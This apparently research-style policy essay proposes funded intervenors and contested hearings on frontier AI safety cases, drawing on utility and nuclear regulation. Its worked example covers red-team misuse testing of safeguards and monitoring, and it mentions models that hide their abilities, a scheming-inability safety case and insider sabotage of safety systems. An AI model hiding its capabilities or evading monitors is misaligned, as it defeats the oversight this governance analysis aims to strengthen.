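Minnesota still compensates a group only if the commission adopted at least part of its position. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Report to the Legislature on Operation of the Public Utilities Commission Participant Compensation Program* (2026) lists awards of about $124,000 in 2024, $20,000 in 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. The larger utilities had no general rate cases that ended in that period, so the test may not be the main reason for the drop. Minnesota also awarded nothing from 2012 to 2019, under an older and narrower law.

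A safety regulator should want to hear from people who live next to a hazard, even when they turn out to be mostly wrong, but a strict test can deny them funding. In Washington State, the Puyallup Tribe challenged Puget Sound Energy over a liquefied natural gas plant next to its reservation. The Tribe's evidence covered the risk of a catastrophic explosion, toxic air pollution, and the share of the plant's cost that ordinary customers would bear. The commission rejected most of the Tribe's arguments but still awarded it $45,000, finding that its work was focused and its expenses reasonable. Under Illinois's old rule, the Tribe might have received nothing.

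Paying every intervenor who tries would be too generous. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Interim Opinion Revising the Intervenor Compensation Program and Inviting Legislative Amendment Proposals* (1998) rejected a proposal to pay for any "good faith" effort, because it would have made the test for payment meaningless as a control on spending. But the commission does pay for some losing arguments. In one decision, it disagreed with an intervenor on an issue but still paid for the work, because the intervenor's unusual point of view had improved the deliberations.

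Even California's more flexible test works badly when a case ends early. In 2011 AT&T gave up its plan to buy T-Mobile before the commission had ruled on it. The commission paid the consumer groups that had opposed the deal, and AT&T sued. A state appeals court held in 2016 that groups could be paid without a final decision, but only for work that had contributed to specific orders or rulings during the case. An AI developer might withdraw its safety case as soon as an intervenor found a serious defeater. The intervenor might then be paid little, even though the hearing had achieved its purpose.

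### Late payment and other failures

Westbrook and colleagues recommend that states pay intervenors earlier and more reliably. Their publisher, the Environmental Defense Fund, has an interest in this because it intervenes in utility cases. But California's state auditor, who had no such interest, had found serious delays long before.

California law gives the commission 75 days to decide a claim. The California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013) found that the commission had met this deadline for only 20 of 336 claims over five years, or 6%, and had decided 30% of them more than six months late. One group told Westbrook and colleagues that it waits about 30 months on average between the start of a case and payment. Some groups borrow at 9% or 10% in the meantime. The commission adds interest to late awards, but not much. The auditors calculated that the correct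 interest on a $318,000 award was about $560, while the commission's accountants had calculated $22,100.

Groups that can't wait this long stay out, which helps explain why a few organizations get most of the money. Ten intervenors received 84% of the $25.5 million that California awarded between 2008 and 2012. The Utility Reform Network received about half, and these awards made up 89% of its revenue in the most recent year the auditors examined. A group that appears in every case gains experience, but it comes to depend on whoever approves its claims.

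California's controls seem to catch at least some of the duplicated work that interviewees complained about to Westbrook and colleagues. In the 20 decisions the California State Auditor examined closely, commission staff had generally checked whether groups coordinated their work with others. Staff had also cut about 13% from the amounts claimed, mostly because of high hourly rates and excessive hours. The auditor thought this kind of review was more useful than inspecting a group's books, because someone who wanted to cheat could write down extra hours.

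The same controls frustrate honest groups when nobody can predict how the commission will apply them. One frequent intervenor requested the same rate for the same lawyer in three cases, and the commission approved three different rates. Another kept careful records, had hours cut from its claim for seemingly arbitrary reasons, and admitted it was tempted to inflate the next one. Agreeing on a budget and hourly rates before the work starts would avoid most of these disputes.

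California was also weak on conflicts of interest. State law barred payment to certain representatives of small businesses if they had a conflict from earlier work before the commission, but the commission had no procedure for checking this. No rule prevented a group from also taking outside money for the same work, though this seemed uncommon among the ten largest recipients.

Finally, politicians can cut a program even when taxpayers don't pay for it. In 2015 Wisconsin's legislature reduced the annual limit on intervenor spending from $1,042,500 to $371,200, although the money came from utilities. The governor vetoed other changes but could not restore the funding. Indiana avoids this problem with a trust, which began with $3 million from a settlement over an abandoned nuclear plant and spends roughly what its investments earn. But the trust's five-member committee chooses its own successors,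 makes decisions by phone and email, and does not publish its awards. An AI fund would need similar protection from the legislature, but it would also need to make its decisions openly and publish its awards.

### The federal experiment

In 1975 Congress allowed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to pay the legal, expert and other costs of people who took part when it made rules for businesses. According to *Funding Public Participation in Agency Proceedings* (Boyer, 1980), an evaluation of the program's first four years, the FTC was the first major federal regulator with explicit authority to do this. It had neither requested nor expected the power.

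By 1979 the program had become part of a bitter dispute about the agency's future. *Kept Critics* (1981), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, reported that the FTC had handed out nearly $2 million. It cited testimony to Congress that 95% of the money awarded between November 1978 and May 1979 went to supporters of more regulation. That figure does not prove favoritism, since many of the businesses on the other side could pay for their own lawyers. But the FTC was both proposing the rules and choosing which commenters to pay, so it had an obvious incentive to favor those who agreed with it.

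Boyer blamed much of the trouble on the FTC's limited resources and on a conflict between the law's "technocratic" and "democratic" aims, which were roughly to obtain useful evidence and to give more people a voice. A grant that serves one aim may do little for the other. Boyer concluded that nobody could say whether the program had succeeded until Congress decided how much weight each aim should have. A law on AI hearings should set those weights at the start. If the main purpose is to test safety claims, funding should depend more on a group's technical skill than on how many people it represents.

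The program was also expensive to run. GAO's *Fiscal Controls in the Federal Trade Commission's Public Participation Program Should Be Strengthened*, a federal audit, reported that the FTC expected to commit at most $375,000 in grants in the 1979 fiscal year and to spend about $93,000 on administration, or about one dollar for every four in grants. In 1979, ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended quick decisions on applications and advance payments. Westbrook and colleagues recommended similar measures in 2026.

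Other federal agencies had no such law and disagreed about whether they needed one. The Comptroller General, who advised agencies on what they could legally spend, thought many of them could pay participants if this was necessary for a full and fair decision. In 1977 a federal appeals court held, in a case about the Federal Power Commission, that only Congress could authorize such payments. The Justice Department treated that ruling as limited to one agency, and in 1978 a district court let the Department of Agriculture fund a consumer group's study of its proposed rules. A divided appeals court later struck down a similar program at the Food and Drug Administration. An AI regulator that relied on implied powers could spend its first years defending the payments in court, so the law that creates the hearings should also authorize the funding.

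The NRC refused to pay intervenors in 1976. It objected to spending public money on "a private viewpoint", and thought an unelected commission should not do so unless Congress expressly told it to. Congress instead barred such payments in the NRC's spending laws, and a 1992 law extended the bar to later years.

Canada's Parliament gave the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission explicit authority to fund participants, and the commission has done so since 2011, with a separate committee reviewing the applications. But participants in its hearings mostly present their views and answer the commissioners' questions, and they do not normally cross-examine the company. In the United States, opponents of a reactor can get stronger procedural rights but no money from the regulator. An intervenor in an AI hearing would need both funding and strong procedural rights.

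### Who could do the work on AI?

Utility intervenors can hire from a large pool of accountants, economists and engineers. Far fewer people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned while working for a developer. Developers also tend to work with the same few testing organizations. METR, for example, has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Donor funding does not fully solve the problem. Two of the largest private donors to AI safety research, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, invested in Anthropic in 2021. A donor may have no influence over a group's findings, and both men could reasonably say they invested because they cared about safety. But if a group funded by one of them opposed OpenAI's next release, OpenAI would point out that the donor might profit from the delay. If the group was lenient towards Anthropic, others would suspect it of protecting the donor's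 investment. A levy on all frontier developers would avoid this, because no single company or donor could withdraw the money.

### What one team would cost

Suppose a hearing takes four months and an intervenor needs four technical people throughout to study the safety case, write data requests, run new tests and prepare testimony. The rate for lawyers below is the one the NRC uses for applicants. The other figures are assumptions.

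| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Four people for four months, each costing $400,000 a year with overhead | $533,000 |
| Lawyers | 600 hours at $459 | $275,000 |
| Outside specialists, such as a biologist | 200 hours at $400 | $80,000 |
| Computing and a secure workspace | Lump sum | $150,000 |
| Total | | $1.04 million |

The total is close to the largest award the California auditors found, $1.1 million for work on a three-year dispute over a power line, and almost 14 times Minnesota's cap for a contested case. Pay is the least certain assumption, because developers compete hard for the same people. If each technical person cost $800,000 a year, the total would be about $1.57 million.

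A cheaper review is possible. Barrett's team spent four person-months on DeepMind's safety case, which would cost about $133,000 at $400,000 per person-year. But that team had no discovery, ran no tests of its own and did not need lawyers.

Under California's method of payment, a team that spent $1.04 million over four months and was repaid 30 months after the case began would owe about $230,000 in interest at 9.5%. Under Michigan's rules, the team could receive up to $883,000 as it worked and would wait only for the last $156,000.

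Ten hearings a year with two teams in each would require about $21 million in grants. If five developers shared this equally, each would pay about $4.2 million a year. That is less than the cost of two days' delay in the earlier example, where a month's delay costs a developer $100 million.

### A fund for AI hearings

Michigan's model suits this work best, with a few changes. The board should award grants before a hearing starts, at agreed rates, and pay most of the money as teams spend it. To limit duplication, it could assign each major claim in the safety case to one team, adding a second team only for the claims on which everything else depends. Teams should earn the final 15% by doing the work they promised and reporting it honestly, even if they found no defeater or the presiding officer disagreed with them. A team that did poor work would lose the final payment and have trouble getting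 another grant, which should discourage groups that join only for the money.

Skilled people may not accept work that lasts only four months. The board could offer some teams contracts for a year or more, at about $3.1 million a year for a team that handles three hearings. This would recreate California's small circle of regular intervenors, which is hard to avoid in a field with so few experts. The board could reserve part of the budget for newcomers.

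The levy should also pay for a standing public advocate, since the evidence from utility cases is strongest for these offices. The advocate's staff could examine claims that no outside team wants to take on. Private teams would still be useful, because they may suspect things that the advocate does not. California's public advocate had 137 authorized positions in 2012 and took part in 176 proceedings, but its acting director told the auditors that intervenors added expertise and raised issues the office did not address.

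Conflict-of-interest rules have to be strict about money without excluding people who have relevant experience. Nobody on a funded team should be paid by a frontier developer or own shares in one, including the applicant's competitors. Former employees should be eligible if they disclose their history and have given up their shares, since they may know better than anyone what to ask for in discovery. Groups should name their large donors, disclose those donors' investments in AI companies, and show that the donors have no say in the case. An agreement that only gives an evaluator access to a company's models should not disqualify it, provided the law protects that access from retaliation. Without this exception, the rules would exclude many of the people best able to do the work.

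The board itself needs tighter rules, which are practical because its members need not be top technical experts. They should have no recent ties to developers or to groups that apply for funding, as in Michigan. They should publish every award with reasons, and the regulator should have no vote. The law should set the levy by a formula, so that a legislature could not quietly cut the fund in its annual budget.

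Jacobs (2024) argues from the history of energy regulation that modest efforts to widen participation can succeed, while more ambitious ones generally falter. That is a good reason to start with two teams at one hearing, which would cost about $2.1 million. The board could find out whether enough qualified people apply before it tries to cover every frontier developer.

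## How would a hearing on an AI safety case run?

A hearing on a frontier model could take about 16 weeks, and more than half of that could overlap with the developer's own testing. The parties would ask most of their questions in writing, then spend a few days in a hearing room on the disputes that could change the decision. In the United States, a legislature would have to write the main rights into law, because courts seldom add trial procedures on their own.

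### Existing proposals

The closest published design is probably the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington research organization. According to thezvi in *RTFB*, the developer of a "high-concern" system would need separate permits for its hardware, training, model weights and deployment. Three randomly chosen human "AI Judges" would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. A developer that lost could appeal to a board and then to a court.

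Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that the government could block speech before publication. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal paper on approval rules for AI models, also treats free-speech lawsuits as a risk, but concludes that careful lawmakers can regulate effectively.

thezvi supported much of the bill but objected to its appeals. Criminal courts let defendants appeal because punishing an innocent person is a terrible mistake. With AI, the worse mistake is to release a dangerous model, yet the company would get several chances to win. Jules Robins, who also read the bill, liked that a second official in the agency would have legal standing to challenge its head for not being cautious enough. This official would do part of an intervenor's job, but would still work for the agency.

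The Center's next bill relied more on neutral examiners. Private auditors would certify a developer's safeguards, and a new federal office would review the audits before issuing permits (Center for AI Policy, 2025).

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes government examiners who would supervise developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The same group's *The Frontier Scenario* describes how this would work at a fictional company. The company gives 45 days' notice before using a new model internally, and government specialists test the model for 30 days. They find stronger hacking abilities than the company did, and the company has seven days to respond. The public never hears about the dispute. Examiners who work at a company for years would notice things an intervenor could not, such as a six-week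 evaluation that suddenly takes two weeks. But outsiders could not tell whether the examiners had become too friendly with the company.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides a hearing only for developers. If the Secretary of Commerce provisionally suspends a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the developer has 10 days to apply for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the application, give the developer all the information behind the order, and show that adequate evidence supports it. A safety group that thought the Secretary should have suspended a model would have no right to a hearing. The forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* argues that the bill would let officials see a lot but act only on large events.

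American officials have held up some models without any such procedure. In 2026 the government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, and the company shut them down for 19 days. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes a review process with no published criteria or defined timelines. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes government approval of AI models but argues that even a formal approval system would be better than the current process, because officials would have to publish their reasons and allow scientific criticism and appeals. A contested hearing would meet these conditions, so it might appeal to some people who dislike AI regulation.

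### What starts a hearing

Requiring a hearing for every new model would be simple and hard to evade, but most hearings would concern models that add little danger. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill had a similar problem. It would require developers to get a new permit for each substantial change, and thezvi worried about how many permits ordinary business would need.

A capability threshold would limit hearings to models that can do something dangerous. However, finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold requires testing, and the developer usually runs the tests. The computing power used in training is easier to measure, and the FRONTIER Act and the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint both set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. But the blueprint calls this an imperfect proxy, because better algorithms may let developers match today's frontier models with less computing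 power.

A hearing could also examine a company's general safety framework. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulation should address a developer's activities as a whole, because some risks, such as an insider sabotaging the company's safety systems, do not come from any particular model. A hearing on the framework would suit such risks, but it would probably miss a flaw in the tests of one model, such as the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey.

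Hearings would work best if each developer defended its framework once a year and a model got its own hearing if it crossed a capability threshold in tests by the developer or the regulator. The regulator could also call a hearing on its own initiative, and an intervenor could petition for one, so that developers could not avoid hearings the way some utilities seem to avoid rate cases.

The hearing should take place before a developer uses the model widely inside the company or releases it to the public. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early paper on licensing, points out that thieves could steal a model before its release and that a developer may never release some models widely. If the hearing took place before training, there would be little evidence to examine.

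### Who may join and what they must show

Opponents of a reactor can usually show a personal stake because they live near it. Almost everyone has the same small stake in an AI catastrophe, so requiring a personal stake would admit either everybody or nobody. The regulator should instead ask what each group can contribute. The public advocate and the funded teams would join automatically. Anyone else could petition to join by naming a claim they want to test and the expertise they would bring. The presiding board could make groups with the same objection share one lawyer. Members of the public could still comment in writing.

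An objection that says only that "the safeguards are inadequate" gives the developer nothing to answer. But a rule that demands full proof at the start would exclude people who need the developer's documents to find that proof. A reasonable contention would state four things:

- the claim in the safety case that it disputes
- the reason to doubt that claim
- how the decision would change if the doubt is correct
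- what evidence or test would help settle the matter

The board would admit the contention if an informed person could take it seriously and it could affect the decision. The board would leave the question of whether it is correct for the hearing. Funded teams would see the developer's main documents before filing contentions, and could add a contention within a week of receiving a document that raised a new doubt.

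### What the developer must hand over

Broad discovery turns up more than a fixed list of documents would, but it is slower and leads to the kind of secrecy disputes that took up much of the State Farm case. With a fixed list, a developer could comply and still leave out something nobody had thought to include. It makes sense to start with a list and then allow a limited number of further requests.

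The safety case should have the four parts that Buhl and colleagues describe: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Many of the other requirements can come from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Its reviewers wanted to know which decision the safety case supports, which system it covers, how people will use that system, how the developer searched for hazards, and how long the case stays valid. The developer should also hand over every relevant test run, including abandoned ones, its answers to outside evaluators, and any internal dissent report.

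Each team could then send up to 40 data requests, and the developer would have five working days to answer each one. Chat searches would cover only messages from people who designed or ran a disputed test. A named employee should sign each answer. Under the July 2026 version of the Code of Federal Regulations, signing a nuclear filing meant stating that its contents were true to the best of the signer's knowledge and that the signer did not intend to cause delay.

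### Who presides

A hearing before a single judge is cheap and quick, but the judge may not understand the evidence. A panel of scientists would understand it better but might run an unfair hearing. A commenter on the forum version of *RTFB* wanted experts to decide on technical grounds and judges to step in only to keep the process fair.

A board of three could hear the case, with a lawyer running the procedure and two technical members helping to decide it. A proposal published in Lawfare would create "courts" inside AI companies, where five to seven full-time staff would settle disputes about a model's rules. They might investigate for themselves instead of hearing opposing sides. A regulator's board could also ask its own questions, but its members should not work for the developer.

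The regulator could draw each board at random from a pool of about 12 people, after removing anyone with a conflict of interest, so that neither side could pick a friendly board. But thezvi warned that random panels would make decisions less predictable, which is bad for both business and safety. Published reasons and binding rulings on common questions would make the boards more consistent.

### How sure the board must be

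In most civil cases, a party wins if its claim is more likely true than not. This standard works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose the law allows a risk of one in ten million per year. The board thinks there is a 60% chance that a model meets this limit and a 40% chance that its true risk is one in 1,000. The developer's claim is more likely true than not, so the developer wins. But the overall risk is about one in 2,500 (0.4 × 1/1,000), which is 4,000 times the limit.

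The board could use the ordinary standard for simple facts, such as whether a test took place. For the final decision, it should estimate the overall risk, including the chance that the safety case is wrong. When a claim depends on counting successes and failures, the developer should have to support it with 95% confidence.

A standard can also be too strict. No test can give 95% confidence that a model is not hiding its abilities, so a board that required that much confidence might never approve anything. For such claims, the board should state its own probability and explain it, so that an appeal board can check the reasoning.

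The FRONTIER Act instead requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test would let the board consider, for instance, medical research that a delay would hold up. But the hearing would also have to examine the developer's forecasts of those benefits, which are at least as easy to exaggerate as its safety claims. The hearing would be shorter if the regulator set a fixed limit on risk by rule beforehand.

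### What the decision can order

A board that can only approve or refuse a model will be tempted to approve weak safety cases, because a refusal is so expensive. The board should therefore also be able to order another test, require closer monitoring or limit who can use the model. A developer that loses should be able to revise its safety case and try again. The board should leave fines to the courts. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties, and a developer facing a fine might make a similar argument.

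Someone also has to decide what happens to the model while the parties argue. The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint would halt further development or deployment until the parties resolve a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. This is cautious, but in an open hearing any opponent could stop a model by starting a dispute. Only a contention that the board has admitted should delay a release.

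*The Frontier Scenario* lets the company use its model if the government's specialists find nothing within 30 days, because "a gate without a timetable is an indefinite hold". Automatic approval would protect developers from a slow regulator, but it would also reward a developer for wasting the board's time. A better remedy for a missed deadline would be to let the developer ask a court to order a decision within two weeks.

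### What happens when the model changes

Developers often keep training a model or adjusting its safeguards until shortly before release. Developers might put off safety improvements if every change restarted the hearing, but if the board ignored all changes, it might approve a different version of the model from the one released.

The developer should therefore report each change within two working days and say which claims it affects. The board would reopen only those claims. A change that gives the model a new dangerous ability would need a new filing. It would also help if developers explained in a safety case what observed behavior would make it invalid. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case suggested this because developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities they claim a model lacks.

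Restrictions should carry over to new versions more easily than approvals. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would normally cover modified versions of the named model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. A board could use the same rule for its restrictions. But an approval should not automatically cover a modified version, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards.

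### A timetable

The table shows a standard track for new models and a fast track for models that differ only slightly from one the board has already reviewed.

| Step | Standard track | Fast track |
|---|---|---|
| Developer files its safety case and documents | Week 0, in draft | Week 0, with a list of changes |
| Intervenors and staff file contentions | Week 3 | Week 1 |
| Board decides which contentions to hear | Week 4 | Week 2 |
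| Data requests and new tests end | Week 9 | Week 3 |
| Developer freezes the model and files its final case | Week 9 | Already done in week 0 |
| Intervenors and staff file written testimony | Week 11 | Week 4 |
| Developer replies, and opposing experts list what they agree on | Week 12 | Week 5 |
| Oral hearing | Week 13, up to five days | Week 5, one day |
| Closing briefs | Week 14 | None |
| Decision with written reasons | Week 16 | Week 6 |

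On the standard track, the decision comes seven weeks after the developer freezes the model. If the developer needs three weeks to prepare for release anyway, the hearing delays release by four weeks. Under the assumptions in the earlier cost example, that delay would be worthwhile if the chance of a catastrophe were above about 0.5%.

These deadlines are tight, so a funded team would need its experts and security checks in place before week 0. A developer that answered data requests late could use up much of the time allotted for new tests, so each day it is late should postpone its own decision date by a day.

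The board should decide who qualifies for the fast track. The 2024 model bill had a fast-track form of less than two pages for uses such as weather forecasting and image generation. thezvi objected that a system's underlying abilities matter more than its intended use. To qualify, a developer should therefore have to show that the new model scores about the same as the old one on the regulator's tests of dangerous abilities.

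If the board admits no contentions, it does not need to hold an oral hearing. The staff would still review the safety case, and the board would decide in week 10, or in week 3 on the fast track.

### Hearing common questions once

Some questions will come up in almost every case, such as how many tests a developer needs to support a forecast, or how far anyone can trust a model's written reasoning. The regulator could settle each in a separate hearing of about 24 weeks, open to all developers and intervenors. Written comments would be cheaper and are probably enough for routine questions. Cross-examination is more useful when the regulator's own experts disagree, as happened in the dispute over emergency cooling for nuclear reactors.

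No model would have to wait for a common hearing to end, but until it did, intervenors could still raise the same question in individual cases. This would avoid a repeat of the Pilgrim case, in which the plant got its license while the national cooling hearing was still going on. Each common ruling should expire after two years, and a party could challenge it sooner by showing that a particular model was different.

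### An invented example: 3,000 tests with no success

Suppose a developer wants to release a model to the public. Its safety case forecasts that fewer than one in 10,000 attempts to misuse the model for a serious cyberattack will get past the safeguards. Testers made 3,000 attempts and none succeeded. The developer expects 50,000 real attempts a year, so its forecast implies fewer than five successes a year. The regulator's rule allows up to five.

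An intervenor files a contention that the developer's 3,000 tests are too few. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for *n* = 3,000.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 3,000 tests | Expected successes in 50,000 real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 5 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 10 |
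| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

The tests would often show no success even if the true rate were several times the forecast. They rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 1,000. When no test succeeds, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of independent tests, so the developer would need about 30,000 such tests to lower it to one in 10,000.

At the hearing, the intervenor's lawyer could put these questions to the developer's statistician:

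1. If one attempt in 2,000 really succeeds, how often would 3,000 tests show no success?
2. What is the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence?
3. At that rate, how many of the 50,000 attempts you expect each year would succeed?
4. How many tests with no success would you need to support your forecast?
5. How many different methods did the testers use, and how many attempts were variations on the same method?
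6. Did the testers have as much time to learn from failure as a determined attacker would?
7. Did anyone leave an attempt out of the 3,000, and if so, why?

An honest statistician would answer the first four questions with 22%, one in 1,000, 50, and about 30,000. The intervenor could have worked out these answers from the published safety case, but would need discovery to check the answers to the other three.

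The fifth question could weaken the safety case the most. Suppose the testers had used only 60 methods and tried 50 variations of each. If all the variations of a method succeed or fail together, the developer has only 60 independent tests. The highest plausible success rate would then be about one in 20, or roughly 2,400 successes a year. But in this example, the logs show that 100 testers worked separately and rarely repeated a method, so the board can treat the attempts as roughly independent.

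### The developer's best reply

The developer's lawyer would then ask follow-up questions to bring out two points. The first is that one in 1,000 is the highest rate the tests leave plausible, not the best estimate. The second is that the developer would expect the tests to produce no successes if its forecast were right.

The stronger point is that the tests covered only the safeguards that block a request. The developer also monitors accounts and can stop a user before an attack is complete. If monitoring stops nine out of ten people who get past those safeguards, the final success rate is one in 10,000, even in the worst plausible case.

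The developer could support this argument with 44 more tests instead of 27,000. To be 95% confident in the combined result, it can require 97.5% confidence in each part. At that level, the 3,000 tests rule out failure rates above about one in 810 for the first safeguard, so monitoring may miss no more than about 8% of the attempts that get through. Catching 44 out of 44 such attempts would be enough to show this.

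The 44 attacks used to test monitoring would have to resemble attacks that beat the first safeguard, and the testers never found one. They could switch off the first safeguard and see what monitoring catches. However, an attacker skilled enough to beat the first safeguard may also be unusually good at avoiding monitoring. The intervenor's experts should therefore help choose the attacks.

### The ruling

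The developer has not yet run any of these tests, so the board might rule as follows:

> The developer must show that no more than five misuse attempts a year are likely to succeed. We accept that its testers made 3,000 roughly independent attempts and that none succeeded. The true success rate may be as low as the developer forecasts. But if it were one in 2,000, there would still have been a 22% chance that every test attempt failed, and we would expect 25 successes a year. The tests do not rule out a rate that would produce 50. The developer reasonably asks us to take account of its monitoring, but we cannot give this weight until someone has tested how often monitoring stops a person who has beaten the first safeguard. We therefore refuse general release. The developer may offer the model to verified customers if it limits their number so that we can expect no more than 5,000 misuse attempts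 a year, which would mean five successes even at a rate of one in 1,000. If it detects more than 400 attempts in a month, it must stop adding customers and tell us within two days. It may return on the fast track with about 30,000 independent tests, or with tests of its monitoring against attacks that the intervenor has helped to choose.

The board has not found that the forecast is false. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the ruling delays a model that meets the limit. The developer could have avoided the delay by testing its monitoring before it filed.

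The calculation also assumes that real attackers behave like the testers. After a public release, someone who finds a method that works may share it, and thousands of people could then copy it. Even 30,000 tests without a successful attack would not rule this out, so the board should require the developer to report any method that works and block it quickly.

### The legal powers a regulator would need

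A regulator cannot hold this kind of hearing just by announcing one. It would need five powers in law.

| Power | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| To approve, restrict or refuse a model | The parties have no decision to contest |
| To compel documents and witnesses | The developer chooses what its opponents see |
| To admit outsiders as parties with a right to ask questions | Outsiders can only comment |
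| To raise a levy and fund intervenors | Only groups with rich donors can take part |
| To make decisions that courts can review | The regulator can ignore the record |

Existing budgets would not cover many hearings. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing center, at $15 million. The grants for ten hearings in the earlier example would cost $21 million, not counting the regulator's own staff.

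Two Supreme Court cases show why the law has to spell out the parties' rights. In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), railroads challenged charges for using other companies' freight cars. The Interstate Commerce Commission had accepted only written evidence before setting the charges, although the statute required it to act "after hearing". The Court held that these words did not entitle the railroads to an oral hearing or cross-examination. When an agency makes a general rule, federal law requires a trial-like procedure only if a statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing" or uses words that clearly mean the same thing.

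In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously held that agencies may offer more procedure than the law requires, but that courts may not force them to, except perhaps in extremely rare circumstances. The Atomic Energy Commission had held a hearing for a rule on the environmental effects of reactor fuel and waste, but did not allow discovery or cross-examination. A federal appeals court overturned part of the rule because it found these procedures inadequate, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision.

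Both cases were about general rules. The law is less settled for decisions about a single company, such as whether to grant it a license. A developer might argue that the Constitution guarantees it a hearing before the government blocks its product. An outside safety group usually has no property at stake and could not easily make that argument, so its right to a hearing depends much more on the words of the statute.

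The FRONTIER Act would give such a group very few procedural rights. Officials would make rules through ordinary public notice and comment, so under *Florida East Coast* nobody could insist on cross-examination. The bill also does not require the developer's own emergency hearing to be "on the record".

Even those words would not be enough. Under federal law, an agency deciding on a first-time license may take all the evidence in writing if this does not harm any party's case. It also needs separate authority to issue subpoenas. A law on AI hearings should therefore state that intervenors can obtain documents, question witnesses where written answers are not enough, and receive an answer to their main arguments in the final decision.

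Intervenors may be unable to appeal a decision in federal court. They would have to show a concrete injury of their own, and a small added chance of a catastrophe that would affect everyone may not count. Congress can let a group take part in a hearing, but it cannot waive this constitutional requirement. An appeal board inside the agency would not have to apply it, so the board could hear intervenors and developers on equal terms. That would also answer thezvi's complaint that only companies get another chance.

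A state could create its own hearings, since state courts do not have to follow the federal rule on who can sue. But the FRONTIER Act, if passed in its July 2026 form, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside assessment or incident reporting. This would probably rule out a state hearing that required a developer to hand over its safety tests and get approval before a release.
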